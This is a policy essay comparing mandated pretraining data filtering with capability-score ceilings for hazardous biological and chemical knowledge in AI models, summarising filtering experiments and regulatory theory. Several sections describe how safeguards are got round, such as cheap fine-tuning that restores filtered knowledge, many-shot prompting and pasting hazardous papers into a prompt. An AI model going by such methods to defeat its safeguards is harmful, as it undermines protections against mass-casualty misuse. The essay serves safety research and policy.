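# Prescribing data filtering or setting capability limits: two ways to regulate hazardous knowledge in AI models

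## Two ways to regulate what a model knows

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text, some of which is relevant to making biological or chemical weapons. Hazardous knowledge is information in a model that would materially help someone cause mass harm, chiefly with such weapons. A government that wants models to hold less of it can regulate in two ways. It can prescribe a means, by requiring developers to remove the dangerous material from the training text, or set an outcome, by requiring a model to score below a limit on a test of dangerous ability and leaving the method to the developer. Lawmakers have faced the same choice over power plants, diesel engines, medicine packaging, buildings and banks, where they have a much longer record than anyone has with AI.

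### How a model comes to hold knowledge

A language model begins as a network of random numbers, often billions of them, called weights or parameters. It gains most of its factual knowledge in a stage called pretraining. The developer splits text into short fragments called tokens, has the model predict each next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. To predict the next word of a virology paper well, a model has to learn some virology. Developers don't enter these facts one by one, and the model has no table of facts from which an engineer could later delete an entry. Developers later train models to refuse dangerous requests, and researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" whole subjects. But *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the research group EleutherAI and the British government's AI Security Institute,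 reports that existing unlearning methods fail under attack and can have serious side effects.

Much of the knowledge that counts as hazardous also has legitimate uses. WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biological knowledge, includes a question about which viral vector carries genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which gene therapists also need to know. The experts who wrote the test deliberately chose questions about knowledge that is closely related to weapons work but harmless in itself. A WMDP-Bio score is therefore a measurable proxy for the harm that a rule aims to prevent. O'Brien and colleagues, who rely on the test, say that it does not measure a model's ability to help with a weapon, which may also depend on skills such as interpreting images or operating software tools.

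Pretraining data filtering removes selected material before training begins. This is difficult because a modern training set contains hundreds of millions of documents. O'Brien and colleagues designed a filter with two steps. First, they had another language model compile a blocklist of terms from 24,453 documents on the hazardous subject, and they kept every training document that contained fewer than two of those terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this step. The rest could go on to a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples, which estimated the probability that each document was hazardous. The filter then removed any document that scored above a set threshold. The classifier used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model itself.

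A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, or what it can help a person do. Cheap evaluations resemble school exams. More expensive ones have specialists try to extract dangerous help, or compare people who have the model with people who do not. The result of any evaluation depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. A model that fails a question without examples may answer it when the prompt also contains sixteen solved ones, one of the attacks in *Deep Ignorance*. So a low score can mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that the testers did not try very hard.

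Who holds a model's weights also matters. A company that keeps them on its own servers can monitor what users ask and block what the model answers. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer has no such control and cannot recall the copies. Tamper resistance then becomes important, meaning how hard it is for someone to restore an ability that a safeguard removed. A regulator's only chance to act is before an open-weight model is released.

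### Two specimen clauses

Either rule fits in a sentence. A filtering mandate might read:

> The developer shall remove hazardous biological and chemical material from the data used to pretrain a model, before pretraining begins.

That leaves most of the work undone. The drafter still has to define:

- Which material is hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues started from a collection that the makers of WMDP-Bio share only with users who register. A statute would need something similar and somebody to keep it current, and a government could hardly print the collection in its official gazette.
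- How much error the law tolerates, in both directions. The team's strict filter dropped every document that tripped the blocklist. Their looser one used the classifier to rescue some documents in the last phase of pretraining, and removed 4.96% of that phase's documents where the strict one removed 9.36%. A developer could run either and say that it had complied.
- Which stages of training the duty covers, and whether it reaches text that a finished model retrieves with a search tool.
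- Whether the duty is to run a filter or to succeed. If one missed document is a breach, every developer is in breach.
- What records the developer must keep. By August 2025 several leading developers had said in public that they filtered harmful content from pretraining data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none gave precise details of what they removed, how they did it, how much they took out or how they judged the result. No inspector could verify anything from statements like those.

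A capability ceiling might read:

> No developer shall release a model that scores above the permitted level on the designated test of dangerous biological and chemical ability.

Here the method has gone from the text and the trouble has moved into the test. The drafter must define:

- The test, and whether developers may see the questions. On WMDP-Bio, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, where blind guessing among four options would give 25%. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their own models at about the point of reaching 50%, so on the raw test a trick that involves no biology comes within a few points of a model trained on unfiltered text.
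- The permitted level. Most risks vary continuously while a threshold cuts them at one point, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes of thresholds in general, and the number ends up as a compromise between what lawmakers worry about and what somebody can measure.
- How much elicitation the testers must attempt.
- Which version of the model they examine: the one with its refusals in place, the one with a search tool attached or, for open weights, the one that a hostile user has retrained.
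- Who runs the test, and what follows if a better technique later pushes a released model over the limit.

This kind of ceiling is stricter than most capability thresholds in AI policy. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats a capability threshold chiefly as a trigger that requires developers to add safety measures, whereas the specimen clause prohibits them from releasing a model that crosses the line. The same paper distinguishes both kinds of limit from compute thresholds, which measure the number of calculations used in training and serve only to identify models that warrant closer scrutiny.

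### Means or ends, one pathway or the whole problem

Regulators in older fields have a vocabulary for the difference between these clauses, though they use it loosely. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the federal government, tried to clarify it in a 2018 report that the federal pipeline safety agency requested. The report's chapter *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* sorts binding rules by two features. A rule requires either an action (means) or a result (ends), and it addresses either one contributor to a problem (micro) or the ultimate problem (macro).

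| | Means: the rule commands an action | Ends: the rule commands a result |
|---|---|---|
| **Micro:** one causal pathway | Technology-based standards, often called prescriptive. Example: install a particular type of valve. *The filtering mandate belongs here.* | Performance standards. Example: keep sulfur dioxide emissions below a limit. *The capability ceiling belongs here.* |
| **Macro:** the whole problem | Management-based regulation. Example: analyse your own risks, then write and carry out a safety plan. | Liability and general duties. Example: keep the workplace free of recognised hazards. |

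The filtering mandate is easy to place in its cell. The ceiling takes a little more thought, because a rule about results can be mistaken for a rule about the whole problem, which here is an attack that kills large numbers of people. An attack also requires materials, laboratory skill and someone willing to carry it out, and a test score is only a proxy for what the model might contribute. An emissions limit similarly controls what leaves the smokestack rather than the illness that worries the regulator.

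Management-based regulation would require a developer to study how people could misuse its models, plan how to prevent that misuse, carry out the plan and revise it. The developer would choose which filters or tests to use. Under liability, the law prescribes nothing in advance, but the developer pays if harm follows. The National Academies doubt that liability can be the only control where the harm could be catastrophic, since firms may believe that an accident will never happen, and bankruptcy limits what they can pay if it does.

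The label "performance-based" is especially confusing. Some professionals use it for limits on results, and others use it for management rules, which require firms to plan and manage in certain ways but do not set a result they must reach. Writing on AI has inherited this inconsistent use. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) gives as a possible principle that frontier AI systems should be "safe and secure", and notes that principle-based regulation has also been called performance-based regulation. On the grid, that principle is a general duty and has little in common with a numerical ceiling.

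Many actual rules fit more than one cell. The US railroad regulator requires a crash-absorbing design for passenger cars and also sets how much impact the design must absorb in tests. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) takes this example from a Harvard workshop with officials from a dozen agencies. It also describes equivalency clauses, which name a method but excuse any firm that can show equal performance by another route. A deemed-to-comply method is one that the law accepts as meeting a required outcome but does not make compulsory. Either device could combine the two specimen clauses. A law could require filtering unless the developer shows that its model stays under the ceiling without it, or it could set the ceiling and presume that a developer who filters in the approved way has met it.

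The clauses can also have the same effect. If lawmakers set the ceiling at the score that filtered models reach, and no other technique gets an open-weight model below it, every developer of open-weight models would have to filter, even if the law let them choose their method. The White House Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal rulemaking, has called it "misleading and inappropriate" to describe a standard with only one feasible way of complying as a performance standard. Lori Bennear and Cary Coglianese quote the remark in *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, published in The Regulatory Review.

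### The case for performance standards, and the reply

Academics and policymakers have mostly preferred to regulate ends. Under a limit on workers' exposure to a toxic chemical, for example, one factory may improve its ventilation, another may enclose the machine, and a third may switch to a different solvent. Each will pick whatever costs it least, so society gets the same protection for less money. An inventor with a cheaper method can sell it straight away, while a rule that names the equipment gives firms little reason to look for anything better. Firms also tend to know their own operations better than officials do, an assumption that underlies the analysis in *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003). For AI, this argument favours the ceiling. A developer under a ceiling could use filtering, unlearning or a method nobody has yet thought of, and might find a way to preserve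 more of the model's knowledge of ordinary biology, whereas the mandate would require filtering even if a better method turned up next year.

American policy states this preference explicitly. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993, directs federal agencies to specify performance objectives, as far as feasible, rather than the behaviour that firms must adopt. The instruction remains in *EO12866 amended by EO14215*, a consolidated text of the order. President Obama repeated it in 2011. In a paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Montgomery and McLaughlin use two cases from the federal railroad and aviation regulators to show agencies how to move from design standards to performance standards.

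The main sceptic is Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania. He sat on the National Academies committee and co-wrote several of the works above, so the sceptical literature is less independent than the number of titles suggests. He does not reject performance standards, but argues in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* that their superiority remains "largely theoretical" and that one-sided enthusiasm for them may leave regulators less alert to what can go wrong. Firms can use the freedom these standards give them to cheat, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines, or they can honestly meet the letter of the limit while aiming only to pass the test. A limit can also be too narrow. The first American airbag standard relied on crash dummies the size of an average man, and airbags that passed turned out to endanger children and smaller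 adults. New Zealand's building code, which required durability and stability but not weatherproofing, may have failed in a similar way. Performance standards do not prevent legal disputes either. Both environmental groups and businesses have sued the US Environmental Protection Agency over its emissions limits.

There is very little evidence to settle which approach works better. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead searched the academic literature, asked colleagues and wrote to an international mailing list on regulation, but found no systematic study that compared performance standards with the alternatives. Bennear and Coglianese later reported that they knew of no study comparing the two approaches on the same problem. In 2018 the National Academies' *Summary Assessment* still described claims about the merits of each type as too often anecdotal.

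That gap does not support prescriptive rules, which lack the same evidence. Some participants at the Harvard workshop called prescription a "fig leaf", because a rule that names a method can hide the fact that nobody knows what the method achieves. Under the first specimen clause, every developer could filter exactly as the law required without anyone, including the regulator, knowing how much hazardous knowledge the models still held. This is probably the best general reason not to rely on a filtering mandate alone.

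If neither type is better in general, the choice must depend on conditions, which Coglianese and Lazer reduce to two. Performance standards are workable when government can measure the result, or a closely correlated proxy, at low cost. Technology-based standards are workable when the regulated firms are similar and their technology is stable. The case for management-based regulation is strongest when neither condition holds, provided that the regulator can make firms take the planning seriously.

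Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, place AI in that last situation. They argue that general-purpose models have too many uses and change too quickly for a regulator to prescribe either their design or a uniform test. In *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025), they add that even performance standards and liability are unlikely to be strong candidates, because monitoring and enforcement are difficult. Their argument is strongest against rules for AI as a whole, and their examples include self-driving cars, social media and hiring software. Hazardous biological and chemical knowledge is a much narrower target. They accept targeted rules alongside management duties where a risk is well specified, such as requiring a chatbot to answer a request for self-harm instructions with details of a crisis line. It is less clear whether weapons knowledge is specified well enough for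 the same treatment, and the gaps in the two specimen clauses give some reason for doubt.

### Five questions for any rule

Together these conditions yield five questions that apply to a boiler as much as to a language model.

1. **Can anyone measure the outcome before harm occurs?** An instrument in a smokestack can read emissions continuously. Nobody can observe the safety of a nuclear plant in that way, so regulators fall back on predictions, and one participant at the Harvard workshop feared "legitimate self-delusion" among firms whose own calculations make them look safe. A capability score falls somewhere between: it is a real measurement, but of a proxy.

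2. **Does anyone know how the means affects the outcome?** Where failure would be disastrous and an existing technology is known to work, Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead allow that a design standard may be the better choice. Outcome rules need knowledge of this sort too. An official who sets an emissions limit has to know how dose relates to illness, and one who sets a capability ceiling has to know roughly how much danger goes with each score.

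3. **Who can verify compliance?** This normally favours means, because an inspector can see whether the valve is there. Training data is harder to inspect. It sits on the developer's servers, and an outsider would need access to it or a trustworthy record of what the filter removed. Anyone with access to the model can at least repeat a test.

4. **Can a firm game the test?** It may cheat outright, or it may tune its product to the exam and change little else. The more freedom a rule gives over method, the more carefully somebody has to watch how firms use it. Filtering has its own version of the problem, since a developer who writes its own blocklist can write a short one.

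5. **How fast does the technology change?** A rule that names a method ages with the method. Tests age as well: if the questions leak into training data, a high score may show only that the model has memorised the answers. An industry whose equipment lasts for decades can live with a fixed rule for a long time. AI developers release new models every few months, often faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

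## What filtering achieved in experiments

The first specimen clause would require developers to filter their training data, so its value depends on what filtering does to a model. Researchers can study this fairly directly by training two models from scratch with the same design and amount of data, filtering the data for only one, and giving both the same tests. Four teams have published such comparisons since August 2025. All four found that the filtered models knew less about the chosen subject and lost little elsewhere, but the size of the reduction varied widely. One team estimates that restoring the knowledge costs under $100 in computing time.

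### From keyword list to training set

A full filtering pipeline has four steps: a keyword screen, a classifier, removal and replacement. The keyword screen comes first because looking up words takes far less compute than running a model. The classifier is needed because keywords also match harmless documents. "Virus" appears in computer security as well as virology, and "pathogen" appears in food safety leaflets. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents, including both ordinary biology papers and papers used as a proxy for hazardous material, so that it would learn to tell them apart.

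The specimen clause does not mention replacing filtered documents, a step that is easy to overlook. Without replacements, the model is trained on less science overall. O'Brien and colleagues therefore replaced the removed documents with ones that the keyword screen had flagged but the classifier had then cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips.

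Suppose a developer runs a classifier over 100 million documents, of which 10,000 are hazardous. If it catches 95% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it misses 500 hazardous documents and flags about 1 million harmless ones.

| | Hazardous documents | Harmless documents |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 10,000 | 99,990,000 |
| Removed | 9,500 | 999,900 |
| Still in the training set | 500 | 98,990,100 |

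Hazardous text is so rare that a filter that wrongly flags 1% of a hundred million documents discards about 105 harmless ones for each hazardous one. Losing that 1% would matter more than its size suggests, because the classifier is much more likely to discard vaccine research, toxicology and public health than unrelated text such as recipes.

A keyword screen reduces the number of harmless documents removed. If it passed 8 million documents to the classifier, including every hazardous one, the classifier would remove only about 80,000 harmless documents at the same error rate. The true figure would probably be higher, since the documents that reach the classifier are the ones that most resemble hazardous text. A real screen would also miss hazardous documents that avoid the listed words. Instead of using a screen, the developer could lower the classifier's threshold. Catching 99% of hazardous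 documents would leave 100 instead of 500, but if the false-alarm rate rose to 5%, the classifier would also remove about five million harmless documents.

No one yet knows how much a model could learn from the 500 leftover documents. The closest evidence comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, in which Rathi and Radford (2026) randomly flipped some of an accurate classifier's labels. Even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective, and further increases had progressively smaller effects. A developer with a poor classifier could compensate by setting a very strict threshold and training a larger model, though the strictest filters also lowered overall performance. Rathi and Radford also warn that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

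A good classifier does not guarantee a good filter either. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It ranked them by F1 score, which combines the share of hazardous documents that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The top scorer, a prompted version of Anthropic's own Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 0.96 out of 1 but was too expensive to run over the whole corpus. When the team used it to double-check the flags of a smaller classifier, the resulting filter slightly increased the model's harmful knowledge. The smaller classifier, which had scored 0.94, worked better alone, so a regulator who certified filters by F1 score would have picked the wrong one. Chen and colleagues suspect that the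 test documents, which language models had written, were unlike real training data.

### How much the models lost

With the smaller classifier, Chen and colleagues reported that filtering cut harmful capability by 33%. The percentage needs some care. On multiple-choice questions from WMDP, the family of tests that includes WMDP-Bio, the unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%. Each figure has a margin of 0.4 points. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the team counted only the part of each score above 25:

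> (33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%

That is a reasonable way to measure knowledge, since a model that knows nothing still scores 25% by guessing. But the filtered model got only about three more questions wrong in every hundred. The unfiltered model also knew very little, so the experiment is limited evidence about models that know a lot. The team found no significant loss in general knowledge, science questions, prose or code, and the mathematics results were too noisy to interpret. This result would satisfy a statute requiring "a one-third reduction in hazardous knowledge", though a legislator who voted for that wording would probably have expected a larger change than three questions in a hundred.

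O'Brien and colleagues got a much larger effect. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Because test-taking tricks inflate scores on WMDP-Bio, they discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also wrote a harder version of the test in which the model never sees the options side by side. On the harder version, their filtered models did no better than chance, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered one but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a technique that retrains a finished model so that hazardous subjects scramble its internal processing.

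The two teams used different models and different versions of the test, so their numbers can't be compared directly. One likely reason for the gap is that the teams had different goals for the filter. O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much to removing too little, and removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. Chen and colleagues reported the result at a threshold that caused no significant loss on any harmless test. Both teams would have complied with the first specimen clause.

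Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens for greater precision, since hazardous passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents and deleting a whole document also discards its harmless text. In one version, the model could read a flagged token but did not learn to predict it, and in the other, a blank marker replaced the token. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show any dangerous ability, so the researchers removed medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to keep knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

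On medical text, the largest model trained with blanked-out tokens predicted no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. Filtering whole documents instead raised that fraction to about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and became slightly worse at biology. These are the strongest results in the literature, but medicine is also the most distant stand-in for hazardous knowledge. It is a large subject with plenty of text for training a classifier, whereas weapons-related biology is a small part of a science that the developer wants the model to know.

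The fourth comparison used protein language models, which learn from chains of amino acids instead of sentences, by predicting hidden amino acids. Biologists use them for tasks such as estimating what a mutation will do. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, for *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a study led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, among others. Their narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, and their broadest removed all viral proteins and anything closely related to them.

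The losses were selective and grew with model size. Between the smallest and the largest unfiltered model, accuracy at ranking the effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196, on a correlation scale where 1 is perfect. With viral proteins filtered out, it rose by only 0.071. For non-viral proteins the gains were almost identical, at 0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with it. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering has a larger effect on larger models. This is encouraging for a mandate, since the models that worry governments are far larger than any of these, but nobody has published a test of the trend at that size.

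The protein results were also uneven. In the largest model, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the total loss in predicting hidden amino acids. They were also the only family for which the team could be confident that mutation predictions had got worse. Mutation predictions hardly changed for the family that includes influenza. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, which suggests that a filter removes most where the model would otherwise have learned most. The team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some of the detail may be due to chance. Still, a legislature that ordered developers to exclude viral proteins would not get equal protection against each virus, and an average score would hide the difference.

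### The price of putting the knowledge back

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and with the right text they can teach it what the developer left out. Tamper resistance is therefore a matter of how much training this takes. O'Brien and colleagues report that most existing safeguards added after pretraining fail within several hundred steps of further training (a step is one small adjustment of the weights), and often within a few dozen. Their own filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens. Harmless customisation, such as a company adapting a model to its own documents, made circuit breaking ineffective but made no difference to the filtered models.

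Rathi and Radford found a smaller advantage for filtering whole documents, which is what a mandate would most likely require. They compared filtered models with one that had gone through a leading unlearning method, and counted the tokens needed to restore full medical performance. Recovery took only 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after unlearning, compared with about 13 times as many when the filter blanked out individual tokens.

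All of these attacks cost little money. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that restoring their largest protein model costs between $47 and $79, or 12 to 20 hours on a single H100 chip, and that the smaller ones cost much less. They also estimate that one run of the attack in *Deep Ignorance* would take about 10 hours on a slightly newer chip and cost around $50, and they conclude that somebody could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues present their models as resisting this attack, while Maiwald and colleagues treat the end of the attack as the point where the lost ability returns. This disagreement matters less than it seems, because O'Brien and colleagues concede that a few thousand extra steps would add very little to an attacker's bill.

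The computing-time estimate for *Deep Ignorance* assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to train a model. O'Brien and colleagues expect text to be the main bottleneck. The WMDP tests and their accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they are deliberately mild. Dangerous material might be harder to assemble, though nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need. Data is less of an obstacle for protein models, since most of the relevant sequences are already public. Scale AI, describing joint work with Princeton and others, warns that harmful knowledge may persist inside filtered biological models and that common techniques can recover it.

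It is unclear whether undoing filtering will take more retraining as models grow. In the protein study, larger models needed more retraining, both in total and as a share of their original training. Rathi and Radford found that the share fell with size. Filtering's tamper resistance therefore depends on who is trying to undo it. It would stop a casual user and delay an amateur, but it would barely hinder a group with a trained engineer and the right documents.

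### Hazardous text that arrives later

People can also get around a filter without retraining the model. A language model answers from what it learned in training and from the text it is given, which may include a user's prompt, an attached document or web search results. Filtering changes only what the model learned in training. The filtered model can still read, follow an argument and explain a technical passage, because it learned those skills from millions of harmless documents, so it can work with a hazardous paper that somebody pastes in.

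O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use information supplied in the prompt, with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did badly without the abstract but well when the prompt included it. Circuit breaking was a better defence in this case, since it interferes with the model's handling of the subject wherever the text comes from. The team recommends combining it with filtering. But none of their defences, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who retrained the model and also gave it the text.

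They note that if a search tool can find a dangerous document, the person using it can too, so the model may add little. But a model might still summarise twenty papers, reconcile their methods or explain the step that a beginner would get wrong. Developers now routinely sell models as agents that search for themselves, and a mandate that covered only pretraining data would not stop these agents from finding hazardous documents.

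The same weakness can be useful in a model that stays on the company's servers. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a provider could connect a filtered model to a restricted library only for vetted biologists. Rathi and Radford suggest releasing a filtered model to the public and a fully trained one to trusted users. They found that a developer could add the missing knowledge afterwards without training the second model from scratch.

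### The case for naming filtering in law

The idea of mandatory filtering predates most of these experiments. In *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) proposed that developers be required to detect and remove harmful content before training. Government safety agencies would write the criteria, and auditors would check that developers applied them correctly. A forum post, *On excluding dangerous information from training*, recommended excluding weapons-related biology and hacking techniques as a good first test of regulation, arguing that few legitimate users would miss them.

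The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* added less than 1% to the compute needed for training, so it is hard to argue that a filtering rule would burden industry. Filtering also takes place before release, the only time a regulator has any control over an open-weight model.

The best argument for filtering is that it is one of the few safeguards that still work after a model's weights are published. A user who runs the weights at home can leave off any monitors or blocking software, but knowledge filtered out of the model stays missing until somebody restores it. Even if that takes only $100 and some expertise, it is harder than changing a setting.

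A filtering mandate might also change more for biological models than for chatbots, because few biological models have any safeguards now. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey by a research group that tracks AI development, found some safeguard in 95% of leading language models but in only 1.4% of specialised biological ones. The makers of ESM3, a protein model, and Evo 2, a genome model, are among the few that do filter, and they voluntarily left out large sets of viral data.

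The mandate should be narrow, though, because the experiments support filtering out hazardous knowledge better than they support filtering out harmful content in general. Hausenloy and colleagues would have developers remove "malicious, harmful, or unsafe content", which could include racist abuse as well as virology. Other researchers have found that models trained without toxic text can become easier to prompt into producing it, perhaps because a model has to recognise abuse to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering suits precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes.

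### Who decides what is hazardous

Even a narrow mandate must define which data to filter, and the experiments mostly took their definitions from a test. That is acceptable in a laboratory, but in a statute it would leave each developer to decide what to filter, which is roughly what happens now. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that there is no expert-backed guidance on which data poses a meaningful risk, so some developers make their best guess and exclude viral data voluntarily.

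Pannu and other scientists and lawyers have proposed a public answer. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in February, sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels, named after laboratory safety levels. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), defines each level by what a model could learn from the data and matches it with access controls.

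| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below: the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs of who used the data |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in viruses that could cause pandemics among animals | Verified identity |
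| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of the proposed use |
| BDL-4 | Enhanced forms of such traits, in virus families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, the data would stay in secure computing centres, and researchers would bring their programs to it. An independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, security, law and ethics, would turn the levels into objective rules specifying virus families, types of data and quantities. Scientists would first classify their own data, then a committee would check the result within a guaranteed time, and the scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would also cover private laboratories, which American research-safety policies have often left out because those policies apply only to recipients of government grants.

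Such a board would solve one of the drafter's problems with the specimen clause, because the government could explain what it meant by publishing categories instead of a collection of hazardous documents. The board could also revise the categories as evidence came in, without waiting for the legislature.

Bloomfield and colleagues want to control who can obtain newly created data. Their scheme is not a filtering mandate, and they say little about what developers must remove from the text they already have. It covers the kind of viral data that specialised biological models use, but language models also learn from papers, textbooks and websites. It does not address chemical weapons. A legislature could borrow the method, including its levels, board and appeals, but would need a new list for text.

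The levels also rest on the assumption, which their proposers acknowledge, that a model needs laboratory measurements of what a virus does before it can predict dangerous traits. Some models already make useful predictions from genetic sequences alone, and if that became common, the proposers would have to redraw the levels. The protein experiments offer some support for targeting by family, because in the 650-million-parameter models the loss stayed largely within the families that the filter had removed. This also suggests that a filter would do little about any dangerous family that a board failed to name. Maiwald and colleagues also see access controls as a remedy for the low cost of retraining, because an attacker cannot restore knowledge from data that he cannot get.

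### What a mandate could cost, and what it could miss

Restricting data hinders science, most of all in an emergency. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post about the proposal in *Science*, describes a "genuine tension" between tiered access and the need to share data quickly during an outbreak. A follow-up, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), uses the early days of that pandemic as a test case. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. That seems sensible, but somebody would still have to declare the outbreak significant, which is hardest to judge in the first weeks, when data is scarcest.

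Filtering a training set leaves scientists free to share data with each other, but it leaves their AI tools with less knowledge. When Chen and colleagues set the filter too aggressively, knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology suffered most. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes excluding large swaths of data as the main option for biological models, which suggests that removing only the hazardous data is rarely possible. Rathi and Radford, who favour filtering, call it a blunt instrument and say it is hard to get right for knowledge with both good and bad uses.

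Filtering could also create new hazards. A commenter on the forum post objected that a model with no knowledge of hacking would write insecure code, and suspected a similar problem in biology and laboratory safety. The post's author replied that writing safe code and breaking into systems require largely different knowledge. That may be true of software, but in virology the knowledge needed for safe work and for causing harm overlaps more, as the WMDP-Bio question about gene-therapy vectors shows.

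A model can sometimes learn to recognise and refuse dangerous questions about a subject that was filtered out of its training data. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model with blanked-out tokens refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. It apparently learned to tell familiar material from unfamiliar. The model trained on filtered documents refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. A law that only required developers to "filter" would let them choose the method with the worse side effect.

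The most serious problem with a filtering mandate is that the same instruction can produce very different results. In experiments, removing hazardous material before pretraining has led to a slight rise in harmful knowledge, a fall of 2.9 points, chance-level scores, and a loss concentrated in a single family of viruses. An inspector could confirm that each developer ran a filter and could sample the finished corpus, as Chinese rules on training data already provide, but neither check would distinguish the best of these outcomes from the worst. Hausenloy and colleagues mention a softer alternative, in which governments work with developers on filtering instead of compelling them, but officials would still have to test the model to find out what a filter had achieved.

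## What a capability test can establish

The second specimen clause would stop a developer from releasing a model that scores above a permitted level on a designated test. Officials would assess what the model can do, whatever the developer did to the training data, so the clause avoids the main weakness of a filtering mandate. But its effectiveness then depends entirely on the test. Lawmakers worry about an attack that kills large numbers of people, and turning that worry into a number for the statute requires judgement about seven things: the threat scenario, the ability that matters in it, the test tasks, elicitation, the score, the threshold and the safety margin.

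### From a feared attack to a permitted score

A threat scenario specifies who might attack and with what. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) divides biological attackers into four groups, from novices with basic scientific training to state weapons programmes. A model that greatly improves a novice's chances may help a team of specialists very little, so a capability limit designed for one group can miss models that help the other. The size of the attack matters too. California's AI law counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths as catastrophic, while the leading companies wrote their thresholds with much larger attacks in mind. A limit designed for a pandemic could allow models that would help with smaller attacks.

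The next link is the ability that matters. Anterola and colleagues split an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and multiply the chances of completing each one:

> P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Each p is the chance of completing that stage if all the earlier ones succeeded. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 50% chance of planning the attack correctly and a 2% chance of then completing the practical work, so the overall chance is 1%. A model that gave perfect planning advice would double the overall chance to 2%, and further help with planning could not raise it. After that, a test of planning knowledge could not detect changes in the risk.

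Anterola and colleagues think the best models already give nearly as much help with planning as they ever could, and that the physical and hands-on stages now hold attackers back. They expect this protection to weaken as laboratory automation and AI design tools improve. They also warn that simply multiplying the chances of success at each stage understates the risk when an attacker has a choice of routes. If a stage has two independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 19%.

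Nobody can check these probabilities against experience. Cyberattack modelers can consult decades of breach reports, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that their modern success rate is effectively zero. Specialists have to estimate how a hypothetical novice would do at a stage that no such novice has attempted.

Testers then choose tasks to stand in for the ability, and for good reasons they mostly avoid real weapons work. Anterola and colleagues searched seven candidate tests for one that the best models had not already mastered, that the field accepted as valid, and that covered the whole path to an attack. None met all three conditions. Scores also depend on elicitation. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that what a frontier model can do varies with the prompt, the context and the tools connected to it. A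 score therefore describes a model together with a way of using it, and a statute would have to specify both.

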